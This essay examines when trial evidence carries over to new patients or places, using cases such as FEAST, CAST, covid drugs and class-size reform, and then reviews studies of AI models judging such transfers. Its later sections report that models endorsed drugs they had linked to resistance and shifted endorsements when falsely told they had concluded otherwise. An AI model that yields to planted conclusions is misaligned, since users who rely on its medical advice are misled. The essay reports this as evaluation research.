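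*Mortality after fluid bolus in African children with severe infection* (2011) reports the FEAST trial, which took place in hospitals in Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania. Researchers randomly assigned children with a severe feverish illness and poor circulation to a bolus of saline, a bolus of albumin (a protein solution) or no bolus. *Management of severe paediatric malaria in resource-limited settings* reports that the trial stopped early, after enrolling 3,141 children, because of safety concerns. Within 48 hours, 10.6% of the albumin group and 10.5% of the saline group had died, compared with 7.3% of the children given no bolus, a difference of about 33 extra deaths per thousand children given a bolus.

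The obvious difference is that the hospitals lacked intensive care. They had few ventilators, so staff could do little if the fluid flooded a child's lungs. But the investigators' own analysis, *Exploring mechanisms of excess mortality with early fluid resuscitation*, points to failure of the circulation, which boluses were meant to prevent, rather than fluid overload. *Gastroenteritis Aggressive Versus Slow Treatment For Rehydration (GASTRO)* describes one possible reason, which is that blood vessels narrow during shock, perhaps protecting the vital organs, and a rapid bolus may undo this. In a later re-analysis, *Effects of saline or albumin fluid bolus in resuscitation*, researchers also looked for the cause in the children's breathing, brain function and blood chemistry. Anyone could have known beforehand about the lack of intensive care, but not that boluses would make the circulation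 fail.

The paediatrician Trevor Duke and others have questioned how far FEAST's findings apply. *Fluid Bolus Therapy in Pediatric Sepsis* reports that around 70% of the children in the trial did not meet the World Health Organization's definition of shock. The trial also excluded children with severe malnutrition or with gastroenteritis, which causes heavy fluid loss. However, the harm from boluses was consistent across children with malaria, severe anaemia, coma and high blood lactate, a sign that the tissues are short of oxygen. George and Maitland (2025), in *Fluid Resuscitation in Pediatric Cerebral Malaria*, note that boluses are still the standard emergency treatment for shock worldwide.

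This may not even have been a failed transfer. If the case for boluses came from physiology and habit, nobody had reliably shown that they saved children's lives in rich countries. They might harm children there too, with intensive care staff saving enough of them to hide the harm.

The same doubt applies to a trial in Zambian adults with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Cabrera and Pinsky (2015), in *Management of septic shock*, describe the source study, which took place at a single hospital. Patients whose doctors followed a strict six-hour protocol of fluids, blood transfusions and drugs to support the circulation died much less often than those given usual care. Sepsis patients in Lusaka seemed to need a similar protocol. *Clinical characteristics, management, and outcomes of sepsis in Lusaka, Zambia* found that 84% of 161 patients received no more than a litre of fluid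 in their first six hours, and 40% died in hospital.

Andrews, Semler and colleagues (2017) tested a protocol of this kind in 209 Zambian adults with sepsis and low blood pressure (*Effect of an Early Resuscitation Protocol on In-hospital Mortality Among Adults*). In the protocol group, 48% died in hospital, compared with 33% of the usual-care group. The 95% interval is wide, running from a 4% increase in the risk of death to a doubling. According to JournalFeed's *Better Sepsis Care in Resource-Limited Settings*, the protocol group received 3.5 litres of fluid in six hours and the usual-care group received 2 litres. Patients in the protocol group more often developed fast breathing and low oxygen, and almost none of them had access to a ventilator. Their lactate fell faster, so a doctor judging by this surrogate would have thought the treatment was working.

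Shrestha, Dünser and Mer (2017), in *The forgotten value of the clinical examination*, stress the shortage of ventilators. But 90% of the patients had HIV, many were malnourished or at risk of tuberculosis, and the protocol group was much more likely to receive dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure. One trial of this size can't separate these explanations for the result. The differences were already known. The earlier study in Lusaka had found HIV in 68% of sepsis patients, and the FEAST results came out more than a year before the first patient joined the Zambian trial. So there were good reasons to run a trial before adopting the protocol.

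In 2014, after the Zambian trial had finished enrolling, a large American trial called ProCESS reported that patients treated under the protocol did not survive significantly more often than those who had usual care. The benefit originally found at a single hospital may therefore never have existed elsewhere. But the lack of benefit in America doesn't explain the extra deaths in Zambia. Something about the patients, the hospital or the version of the protocol probably made it harmful there.

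### Treating a warning sign

The heart-rhythm drugs that killed patients after heart attacks failed in a different way, because the mismatch was in the outcome. The evidence showed that the drugs stopped extra beats, and doctors inferred that they would also prevent deaths. *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes* recounts that hospitals had treated extra beats for two decades without trial evidence that this saved anyone.

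*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes the design of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which enrolled 1,498 people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. They received encainide, flecainide or a placebo. The investigators randomised people only after checking that a drug suppressed their extra beats, so the treatment had already succeeded by the usual measure. The trial stopped early because people on the drugs were dying at about 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5).

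The extra beats may have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death. *Premature ventricular contractions* cites a 1992 evidence summary that reached this view, although later researchers still thought the beats played a part in causing fatal rhythms. This view would explain why suppressing the beats might not help, but not why the drugs killed people. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scarred heart muscle with a poor blood supply, in which the drugs could set off dangerous rhythms. Before the trial, any doctor could have asked whether the extra beats were a cause or only a sign, but the lethal effect would have been much harder to predict.

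The critics in this case accept the trial but object to how doctors applied it. Guidelines extended the warning from people who had had heart attacks to people with almost any structural heart disease, including thickened heart muscle, for which there were no relevant data. Only 19% of the CAST patients had had an artery opened with a balloon and another 19% had had bypass surgery, so their hearts probably had a poorer blood supply than those of many patients today. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* cites a comparison of 236 people who took flecainide for rhythm problems that start in the upper part of the heart with 154 people from a specialist clinic. Survival over six years was similar, but the groups were small and treatment was not randomly assigned, so the comparison could have missed a moderate increase in deaths.

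An AI model that cites CAST as proof that flecainide is deadly for someone who has never had a heart attack is also drawing its advice from a different case. Caution is still reasonable, because the drug has killed people.

### Two drugs for covid

In early 2020 hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, seemed a good candidate against covid-19. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Viral Characteristics, Transmission, Pathophysiology, Immune Response, and Management*, laboratory work after the 2002 SARS epidemic had suggested that the drug could reduce inflammation and act against the SARS virus, which is related to the one that causes covid-19. Doctors also knew its side effects from long use in malaria, lupus and arthritis. It blocked the new virus in a standard line of monkey kidney cells. A small, non-randomised French study drew wide publicity in March, and on 28 March the FDA authorised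 emergency use, as *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics* records.

The main test was RECOVERY, a British trial in hospital patients. *Current COVID-19 treatments* reports that, among 4,716 of them, 27.0% of those on hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of those who had usual care. The difference could be due to chance. *Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* pooled 13 trials with 18,540 patients and found no benefit. Patients on hydroxychloroquine had about an 8% higher risk of death at 30 days (95% interval from no increase to 16%) and more serious side effects.

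The laboratory results are less clear-cut than the usual explanation, that a dose strong enough to stop the virus would poison the patient. *COVID-19 Therapeutic Options Under Investigation* describes one experiment in which a low concentration, 0.72 micromoles per litre, halved the drug's target activity in the monkey cells. In another experiment on the same kind of cells, a higher concentration had no significant effect on the virus. That concentration, about 3 micromoles per litre or more when converted from weight, is one that patients can reach on approved doses. Later in 2020, researchers reported that chloroquine, a close relative of the drug, did not stop the virus in human lung cells, which the virus can enter by a route that the monkey cells lack.

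That last finding came too late to inform the emergency authorisation, but there were already reasons for doubt. Laboratories had reported conflicting results, nobody had tried human lung cells, and treatments that work in the laboratory or in animals have a poor record in people.

Supporters of the drug fairly objected that RECOVERY's patients were already too ill for an antiviral to help, but *COVID-19 Therapeutics for Low- and Middle-Income Countries* lists trials in early illness, after exposure and before exposure, and none showed that it worked. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* found no evidence of fewer hospital admissions or deaths among people treated at home, but regulators closed this part of the trial early and there were too few such events to be sure. People on the drug did report feeling better two days sooner, but about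 half had been tested for covid and only about a tenth of those had it, so any real effect may have been on other illnesses. They also knew what they were taking, which could have affected when they reported feeling well.

RECOVERY also tested dexamethasone, a steroid that dampens inflammation, and this transfer both held and failed. Trials of steroids in other kinds of lung failure had given mixed results, and observational studies had linked them to more deaths in influenza. Early in 2020 the World Health Organization advised against using them routinely for covid. The investigators compared 2,104 patients on dexamethasone with 4,321 who had usual care, and had planned to look separately at how much help patients needed with breathing:

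| Breathing support at the start | Died within 28 days on dexamethasone | Died within 28 days on usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen without a ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |

Timing is the likely explanation. In severe covid, the patient's immune response does much of the damage to the lungs, and a steroid restrains it. Earlier in the illness, the patient may still need that response to fight the virus. Doctors had suspected this before the trial, so its plan included the comparison.

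Claims that a treatment works differently in some patients usually deserve suspicion because they rarely hold up when tested again. This one was stronger than most. The investigators chose the groups in advance and had a reason to expect a difference, the benefit grew steadily with the severity of the illness, and other trials in critically ill patients pointed the same way. The trial left open whether steroids harm people with mild covid, though people often say they do. For patients who needed no oxygen, the 95% interval ran from an 8% lower death rate to a 55% higher one, a range that includes both harm and no effect.

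If an AI model writes that dexamethasone reduces deaths from covid, the claim is true and the citation will be sound. But someone ill at home who acts on it would be taking a drug that showed no benefit in the most similar patients tested, who, though the closest match, were still in hospital.

### From adults with seizures to children

Epilepsy drugs moved from adults to children more slowly and safely. Focal seizures, also called partial seizures, start in one part of the brain. Many drugs reduce them in adults in randomised trials, and the seizures look much the same in children. For years the FDA still wanted separate efficacy trials in children, which meant giving some children a placebo while their seizures continued.

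Those trials let researchers check the transfer. In 2012 John Pellock and colleagues compared trials of five epilepsy drugs in adults and in children aged 2 to 18. They found similar effects in both groups when each drug was added to the patients' existing treatment. The FDA and academic researchers also found that a given level of a drug in the blood reduced seizures by about as much in children as in adults. In 2015 the FDA began accepting evidence of efficacy from adults for children aged four and over with focal seizures, and it later lowered the age to two. Companies still have to work out the right dose for children and study safety.

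Here the deciding similarity was known beforehand because researchers had measured it for several drugs, using an outcome close to the one families care about. They also limited their claim to focal seizures. Some drugs that control focal seizures can worsen other kinds, such as absence seizures, in which a child briefly goes blank, so a similar effect on focal seizures doesn't show how a drug will affect the other kinds.

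Even this success has a weak point, because when the FDA stopped asking for efficacy trials in children, it also stopped collecting the evidence that could reveal a failure. A new drug with an unfamiliar mechanism might work less well in children than the older drugs did, and doctors would have to notice this in ordinary practice.

### Copying a programme

The nutrition programme that seemed to succeed in Tamil Nadu and did little in Bangladesh depended on mothers controlling the family's food. The designers could have discovered that this differed in Bangladesh by asking families there who did the shopping and who decided what the children ate. The success in India is also less certain than the standard account implies, because nobody randomised villages in either country and other changes in Tamil Nadu may account for part of the fall in malnutrition there. Evaluators also disagreed about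 how small the effect in Bangladesh was, so part of the gap between the two results may come from how people measured them.

The source evidence for smaller school classes was better. In the late 1980s, researchers in Tennessee randomly assigned more than 11,000 young pupils and their teachers to classes of 13 to 17 or of 22 to 25. Pupils in the small classes scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on tests, enough to move an average pupil to about the 58th percentile. In 1996, California began paying schools to cut classes for their youngest pupils from around 30 to no more than 20. A teacher with fewer pupils can give each one more attention in either state, so a similar gain seemed likely.

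California ran no trial. Nearly every school joined within a few years, which left few large classes for comparison, and evaluators could not clearly attribute any gain in test scores to the programme. The shortage of classrooms and qualified teachers was clearer. Tennessee's experiment used schools that had the space and could find the teachers, but California needed thousands of extra classrooms and teachers at once, and the share of teachers in these grades without full qualifications rose from about 2% to more than 12%. Officials could have predicted this by counting classrooms and qualified applicants.

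In 2009 the economists Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin estimated that smaller classes did raise test scores in California when teachers were equally experienced and qualified. In some schools, especially those with mostly Black pupils, the new teachers' inexperience cancelled part or all of the gain. The benefit of smaller classes had therefore carried over to some extent, but introducing them everywhere at once had brought in inexperienced teachers, which worked against it. A single school that could hire one more good teacher might still have been right to follow Tennessee's example.

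### Which warning signs separate the cases

All of these transfers had a plausible mechanism, so having one doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. Neither does how similar the two cases looked. Vemurafenib failed when it was tried in another cancer with the identical mutation, while imatinib worked in a cancer that lacked the protein it was designed to target.

Two other signs better distinguish transfers that failed from those that held. One is that nobody had reliably shown a benefit on the outcome that matters, even in the source. The other is that the target was known to lack a support factor, meaning something the treatment may have relied on.

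| Transfer | Had a reliable study shown the benefit in the source? | Did the target lack something the treatment relied on? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vemurafenib, melanoma to bowel cancer | Yes | Not that anyone knew | Failed alone, worked in a later combination of similar drugs |
| Fluid boluses, rich countries to African children | No | Yes: intensive care | More deaths |
| Sepsis protocol, United States to Zambia | One hospital's study | Yes: ventilators | More deaths |
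| Heart-rhythm drugs, extra beats to deaths | No | Not that anyone knew | More deaths |
| Hydroxychloroquine, cells to covid patients | No | Possibly: a safe dose that was strong enough | No benefit |
| Dexamethasone, other lung disease to covid without oxygen | No | Possibly: harmful inflammation | No benefit |
| Nutrition programme, Tamil Nadu to Bangladesh | Not a randomised one | Yes: mothers' control of food | Little or no effect |
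| Smaller classes, Tennessee to California | Yes | Yes: spare teachers and classrooms | Less than hoped |
| Dexamethasone, other lung failure to covid on a ventilator | Mixed results | No | Fewer deaths |
| Imatinib, leukaemia to gut tumours | Early results only | No | Tumours shrank |
| Epilepsy drugs, adults to children | Yes | No | Similar effect |

Seven of the eight disappointing transfers have a clear "no" in the second column or a clear "yes" in the third. The eighth, vemurafenib, has neither of these warning signs, and neither do the three successes.

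This is less impressive than it looks, because the person filling in the table already knows the results. If imatinib had failed, the obvious entry in the third column would be "yes: the leukaemia protein", and the failure would seem inevitable. If the sepsis protocol had saved lives in Zambia, people would explain that patients who had been getting so little fluid were bound to benefit from more. The facts available beforehand would be the same in both cases. People who know the result pick the difference that fits it, and that difference then seems to have been obvious all along.

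FEAST also shows that a warning sign can justify caution even when the expected harm is not the main one. The lack of intensive care was a good reason to test boluses before recommending them, but the fluid overload that people would have feared was not the main cause of the deaths.

Eleven hand-picked rows are not enough to show how well the signs work. A fair test would have people fill in both columns for a long list of transfers, including unremarkable ones, before anyone knew the results. Some of the signs would then also appear in transfers that succeeded. For example, medicines often work in hospitals with worse equipment than the original trial hospitals had, but people rarely write case histories about these successes.

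The cases are therefore more useful for suggesting questions than for tallying successes against failures. CAST is a reason to ask whether anyone has counted deaths, and the Zambian trial is a reason to ask what the source hospital had for treating complications. The answers should come from the new case. It helps to write down what the treatment needs and what could cancel its effect before looking for precedents. Otherwise it is easy to pick a precedent that supports the preferred answer, such as imatinib, where the transfer held, or vemurafenib, where it failed.

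The son can check the advice about his mother's broken hip for both signs. The first is absent, because the trial was randomised and counted clots that caused symptoms. The second may be present, because weak kidneys would make enoxaparin less safe for her. He should ask for a test of her kidney function before anyone chooses a drug or dose.

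## Using a model to judge the transfer

The son could hand most of this work to an AI model by asking it how his mother differs from the trial's patients, whether the differences matter and how certain the evidence is. Recent experiments show that models can answer some of these questions well, but that a model may answer one correctly and then contradict that answer in its advice. He should therefore ask the questions separately and check the answers as he goes.

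### Noticing that a study is about someone else

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 14 medical claims. Each claim came with some evidence, and the researchers added one more passage to it. In one conversation, they asked each model which of two passages had a particular relation to the claim, such as coming from an independent trial. In a separate conversation, where the model had no memory of the first, they asked it to judge the claim from all the evidence.

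For three of the claims, the added passage reported a good result outside the claim's scope. For example, one claim was about giving the drug olaparib to people with ovarian cancer after their first chemotherapy had worked, but the passage reported a benefit in people whose cancer had come back. For each claim, GPT-5.5 picked the right passage in all ten attempts, and it ignored the out-of-scope passage in all five attempts at judging the claim.

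So a recent model can spot a mismatch when the claim and the passage both make clear whom they are about. But the test counted ignoring a mismatched passage as the right answer, which is often wrong for advice borrowed from a similar case. The warfarin trials did not cover dialysis patients who needed a new heart valve, yet they were the best evidence on bleeding. The person asking needs to know how much a mismatch should lower their confidence, which is harder to judge than whether a mismatch exists.

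### Counting one trial twice

GPT-5.5 did worse when the added passage came from a trial already in the evidence. One claim was that erenumab prevents migraines, and the starting evidence was the main report of the STRIVE trial. The researchers then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE. When asked which of the two was independent, GPT-5.5 chose ARISE all ten times, but when it judged the claim, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent support all five times.

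The same thing happened with claims about an asthma drug and a kidney drug, and in four of five attempts with a claim about pravastatin, a statin. GPT-5.5 did not make this mistake when the added passage was an exact copy of one it already had, so the problem arises when the same trial reappears under a new title with a new analysis.

Whenever a model's answer includes the claim that several studies agree, it matters whether those studies are independent. Combining two independent trials of the same size reduces the margin of error by about 30% compared with one trial, but a second paper on the same patients and the same outcome doesn't reduce it.

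The case for presuming that an effect carries over rests mostly on trials in different populations, which can show whether the effect changes from one to the next. Three papers from the Heart Protection Study would all describe the same people, none of whom had severe kidney disease. A model that lists all three is still drawing on one source case, and if the drug worked because of something those people had in common, all three papers have the same limitation. A later paper can still be useful, for example if it reports longer follow-up or separate results for people with weaker kidneys.

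The mistake can be fixed in at least some models. For two further claims, Krishna and colleagues labelled each report with its trial and told the models to combine the evidence by trial. GPT-5.5 had counted the repeated trial as independent in four out of five attempts for each claim before this change, and never did so afterwards. It still gave the independent trials proper weight every time. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, made the mistake in every attempt with or without the labels.

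These are very few cases. Repeating a question five times tests whether a model is consistent but doesn't add new cases, so 15 wrong answers out of 15 on the first three claims amount to three cases. The researchers also selected the claims to make the contrast clear. The results show that a capable model can make this mistake and that a simple instruction can prevent it, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

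### Stating the problem and recommending the drug anyway

A drug that works against a type of cancer can fail when the cancer has a particular mutation. Imatinib, for example, doesn't work in leukaemia with the T315I mutation. Recommending it to a patient with that mutation would be a failed transfer. This case is unusually good for testing models because experts have already recorded the difference that causes the failure.

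*From Mutation to Medication* (Ashrafi and Daneshjou, 2026) collected 1,464 such cases from five expert databases. Each model received a description of a patient's cancer, the mutation and a proposed drug, and chose from "strongly recommend", "consider", "insufficient evidence" and "do not recommend". Either of the first two counted as endorsing the drug. All ten models answered the 312 cases from the main database, and fewer models answered the rest.

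The first nine models tested on the main database endorsed between 21.8% and 81.4% of failing drugs. These rates are misleading on their own because a model can get a bad one just by agreeing with whatever it is asked. Qwen 2.5 7B had the worst rate, 81.4%, but it also endorsed 82.3% of drugs in cases where the mutation makes the drug work. A model that rejected every drug would have a perfect rate but be useless, because it would also reject the drugs that work.

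The researchers therefore compared each model's answers on the two kinds of case. Suppose that, for one gene, a model endorses eight out of ten drugs that should work and three out of ten that should fail. Its score for that gene is 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points. They calculated this separately for each gene and each level of evidence, then averaged the results, giving more weight to groups with more failing drugs. Six of the models are shown here:

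| Model | Endorsed drugs that should fail | Endorsed drugs that should work | Matched difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.7% | 70.1% | 39.7 (25 to 49) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.5% | 69.4% | 35.9 (23 to 56) |
| o4-mini | 21.8% | 61.7% | 29.0 (21 to 42) |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 79.9% | 16.7 (5 to 24) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.4% | 86.8% | 5.3 (−13 to 20) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.4% | 82.3% | −2.1 (−15 to 4) |

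Without matching by gene, a model could do well by recognising genes that have well-known drugs. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, scored 23 points when the researchers matched only the level of evidence and 4 when they also matched the gene.

GPT-5, the tenth model, scored 38.9, far above OpenAI's older GPT-4o. But it strongly recommended a failing drug in 11.9% of cases, versus 5.8% for GPT-4o. So a model can be better at telling good transfers from bad ones and still be more emphatic when it is wrong.

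The error rates are less certain than the contrast between models. No doctor answered the same cases, so there is no human rate for comparison, and the descriptions left out the patient's earlier treatment. A second database had assessments of 175 of the 312 failing drugs and confirmed resistance for only 41. On those 41, four models endorsed the drug at most 2.4% of the time, so some of the apparent mistakes on the other drugs may be reasonable responses to weak evidence. Ashrafi and Daneshjou also chose the matched comparison after seeing the results of their planned analysis, which had found a clear effect in only three of nine models.

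In a separate conversation, seven of the models were asked whether the mutation was linked to resistance to the drug. They answered yes in 63.5% to 88.5% of cases. GPT-4o-mini answered yes most often, yet it endorsed the drug in 78.3% of those cases. Claude Opus 5 endorsed only 9.9% of the drugs it had linked to resistance. A model may therefore answer correctly about whether a drug will work without taking that into account in its recommendation.

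The researchers then quoted each model's earlier answer back to it before asking for a recommendation. When the model had correctly said that the mutation causes resistance, it now endorsed the drug at most 3.5% of the time. A further test suggested that this reminder is not a simple cure, because endorsements rose when the researchers told the models that they had concluded the opposite. GPT-4o endorsed 60.5% of these drugs at first, 0.9% when reminded of its real conclusion and 95.2% when given the false one. Claude Opus 5's endorsements rose much less, from 9.9% to 17.6%, which could be due to chance.

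Telling the models to consider the evidence for the specific mutation, without quoting any conclusion, hardly changed their answers. So when the prompt did quote a conclusion, the models were following it, whether or not it was right.

Giving the models evidence worked better. When the prompt included the database's statement about the mutation and the drug, the rate of strong recommendations for failing drugs fell from as high as 22.8% to between 0.3% and 3.5%. Six of the seven models also endorsed more of the drugs that should work, so they had not just become more cautious. But the models still endorsed 6.1% to 23.1% of the failing drugs, mostly by choosing "consider", even though the statement nearly gave them the answer. Having only a trial's full text would probably help less.

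### Predicting the effect in a new population

Some researchers ask a model to answer a survey as people in the target population would, given details such as their age, country and education. By simulating many people with and without a treatment, they can estimate its effect where nobody has run a trial. They usually check the method by comparing the simulated answers with real ones.

That check can be misleading. Suppose real people score 60 on a survey without a campaign message and 62 with it, so the effect is 2 points. A model that predicts 58 and 66 is close both times but puts the effect at 8 points. A model that predicts 40 and 42 is 20 points too low both times but gets the effect right.

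Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this on an experiment that compared 11 ways of encouraging concern about climate change among 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small models simulated the participants' beliefs, their support for climate policies and how much effort they put into a task that funded tree planting.

The models predicted individual answers almost as well as standard regression methods, missing by about 25 points on a 100-point scale compared with about 23. But their estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, roughly twice the error of the regressions, which had the advantage of learning from real participants' answers. The estimated effects were hardly more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were more realistic, with a correlation of only 0.10.

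Giving the models examples of real answers from similar people produced the most realistic simulations, but it increased the error in the estimated effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Asking the models to reason from a person's values to their actions reduced that error in eight of the nine. A researcher who could check only the realism of the answers would therefore have picked the wrong method for estimating the effect.

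The models were worst at predicting what people actually did. Among the real participants, belief in climate change and effort on the tree-planting task correlated at only 0.11. In one model's simulations the correlation was 0.39, and up to 0.75 with some prompts, so the simulations exaggerated the link between belief and action. A health service that asks a model whether a leaflet will get more people to attend screening could be misled in the same way.

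Li and Ji cite more encouraging earlier work, in which models correctly predicted the direction of effects and which ones were larger, but exaggerated their size. They suggest using simulations to choose which ideas to test on real people. Their own study used small, old models and only examined experiments about climate change, so a newer model might do better on another subject. One can test this by having the model predict experiments whose results are already known, ideally ones it could not have seen in training. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, adds that a match with human results should hold when the prompt is changed in ways that don't affect its meaning. In one set of moral dilemmas, relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences.

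### How much weight to give the model's confidence

A model will readily rate how certain the evidence is, but its rating may be unreliable. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 openly available models to grade the evidence behind medical claims on a four-level scale. Their grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical tool applied to the models' internal activity did better, though largely by picking up on how the claims were worded.

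The test was hard. The models saw a single sentence and none of the studies behind it. More than 95% of the graded claims came from a database that had scored trials automatically for risk of bias, so the right answer was often just the trial's rank within that database. An expert might not have done much better. The study is a good reason to disregard a model's grade for a claim when the model hasn't seen the evidence, but it doesn't show how well a leading model would grade evidence it could read.

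Models and other software do better when they have the studies, but they remain weak on indirectness. In *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) trained a system on 13,440 ratings from Cochrane reviews. They scored it with F1, which reaches 1 only if the system finds every problem and raises no false alarms. It got 0.78 for risk of bias and 0.75 for imprecision, but only 0.3 to 0.4 for indirectness, inconsistency and publication bias. Reviewers lower ratings for those three reasons much less often, so the system had fewer examples to learn from. The researchers also cite evidence that indirectness takes the most judgement from human raters.

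In a newer study with a much better-looking result, *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence* (Kamso, Whittle and colleagues, 2026), people still did the hard part of rating a transfer. Two people first judged how indirect each study was, and the software only combined their judgements, using fixed rules to rate 374 comparisons between treatments. Where a comparison had more than one study, the rules gave the same overall rating as expert reviewers 96% of the time.

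The GRADE Working Group is building an official tool on similar lines. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes a first version, which applies decision rules under human supervision. The group is still evaluating it. *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) reports from a separate project that the reviewer still has to specify the original PICO question, the source of the baseline risk and which subgroups might respond differently. A judgement about transfer depends on these inputs. None of these projects has measured how well a current general-purpose model rates indirectness by itself.

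Models have done well at a related task, reading and appraising single papers. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models answered questions about research on microbes and cancer. Their long answers were as similar to individual experts' answers as the experts' answers were to each other. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) warns that studies with such good results rarely include safeguards that readers can verify.

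### How to question the model

These findings suggest a way of asking about a transfer:

1. Start a new conversation with the full text of the study, as when checking a citation, but this time leave out the advice and don't say which answer you are hoping for.
2. Ask whether the result applies to the target case, and tell the model not to recommend anything yet.
3. Ask what would make the transfer fail, and what evidence there is for each reason.
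4. If the model cites several papers, have it group them by trial and say who took part in each trial.
5. Check the important answers against the studies.
6. Ask for a recommendation, including the facts you have checked in the question.

For the advice about the broken hip, the son's first message might be:

> This is a trial of aspirin and enoxaparin in people having a planned hip or knee replacement. Does its result on blood clots apply to women over 80 who have had surgery for a broken hip? Please don't recommend a treatment. Which differences between the two groups could change how the drugs compare, and in which direction? For each difference, what evidence is there, and does it come from people with broken hips? What finding would show that the difference doesn't matter?

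A model can produce a plausible reason for almost any transfer to fail, so the son should give most weight to differences supported by a study in people with broken hips.

Leaving out the preferred answer is a precaution. Ashrafi and Daneshjou tested only conclusions they attributed to the model itself, so they can't say whether a user's own opinion would have as much influence. They do cite earlier studies in which models changed their answers under social pressure. Their result is also why the checking comes before the recommendation, since the model may well build its advice on a mistaken conclusion that the son pastes in from the first conversation.

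He can also borrow the idea of a matched comparison. Because weak kidneys make enoxaparin less safe, he could describe two women who are identical except that one has healthy kidneys and the other has severe kidney disease, and ask about each in a separate conversation. If the model gives the same advice about enoxaparin for both, it probably isn't using the patient's details, and he should put little trust in its view of his mother. Different advice is a good sign only if the model gives the right reason for it.

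It also helps to ask the main question again in different words. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) gave models economic games and varied the description while keeping the choices and payoffs the same. The models' decisions often changed with the description, though less so for the one reasoning model the paper mentions. If the answer about a transfer changes with the wording, the son should treat the question as open.

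Asking a second model helps less than it seems to. Two models that are each wrong 20% of the time will both be wrong only 4% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated. But if they make the same mistakes, because they learned from the same papers or found the same abstract, both will be wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement adds nothing. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, the models' long answers were more like each other than like the experts' answers. This was partly because the models wrote more and so had more points in common, but the similarity is still a reason not to count each model as another expert.

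Disagreement between models is more useful. If two models disagree about whether a broken hip makes a difference, the son can ask each for the study behind its answer and read what he gets. He may find that one answer is based on a trial in people with broken hips and the other only on the trial he started with.

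## Deciding whether to act, with a worked case

Suppose the son has checked the studies and thinks it 70% likely that enoxaparin's advantage over aspirin also holds after a broken hip. Which drug his mother should have also depends on how safe each one is for her. If weak kidneys make enoxaparin dangerous for her, 70% may be too low, but if the two drugs are equally safe for her, even 30% would be enough.

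### The threshold for acting

Take a drug that prevents 50 heart attacks per thousand people if its benefit carries over, and causes 10 equally serious bleeds whether it does or not. If the transfer holds, the net benefit *B* is 40 people per thousand. If it fails, the harm *H* is 10. Writing *p* for the probability that the transfer holds, taking the drug does more good than harm on average when

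*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which rearranges to *p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

The threshold here is 10 ÷ (40 + 10), or 20%. Someone who thinks the transfer has a 30% chance of succeeding should therefore take the drug, even though they expect the transfer to fail. A drug that prevents only 12 heart attacks and causes the same 10 bleeds has a net benefit of 2, so its threshold is 10 ÷ (2 + 10), or 83%.

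Pauker and Kassirer introduced this kind of threshold in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who might not have the disease. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, added the risk that the treatment fails, which is closer to the problem of borrowed advice. The simple formula assumes that the advice carries over either fully or not at all. If it might carry over in part, the person can list the possible effects, weight each by its probability and compare the average with the harm.

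### What moves the threshold

According to Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, doctors have made little use of the model, partly because its thresholds seem implausibly far from the ones they act on. One possible reason is that the original version did not explicitly include the patient's values. They add a weight for how bad the patient considers the treatment's harm, compared with the outcome it prevents. Applied to a transfer, their formula is:

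threshold = (weight × risk of harm) ÷ (relative reduction × baseline risk)

With a 1% risk of a bleed, a 25% relative reduction and a 20% baseline risk of a heart attack, the threshold is again 20%. It rises to 40% for a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad as a heart attack and falls to 10% for one who considers it half as bad. If the baseline risk is 5% instead of 20%, the threshold is 80%.

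If the benefit and the harm are both ten times smaller, the threshold stays the same, but the decision deserves less checking because a wrong answer matters less.

Harm counts for less when someone can catch and reverse it. If blood tests let doctors prevent half of the serious bleeds, the threshold falls from 20% to 10%. Doctors have less chance to catch and reverse harm from an operation.

The alternatives matter because benefit and harm are measured against what the patient would otherwise do. Suppose another drug, tested in people like the patient, prevents 30 heart attacks per thousand and also causes 10 bleeds. Compared with that drug, the borrowed drug prevents 20 more heart attacks per thousand if the transfer holds and 30 fewer if it fails, so the threshold rises to 60%. The son faces this choice because his mother will get one drug or the other.

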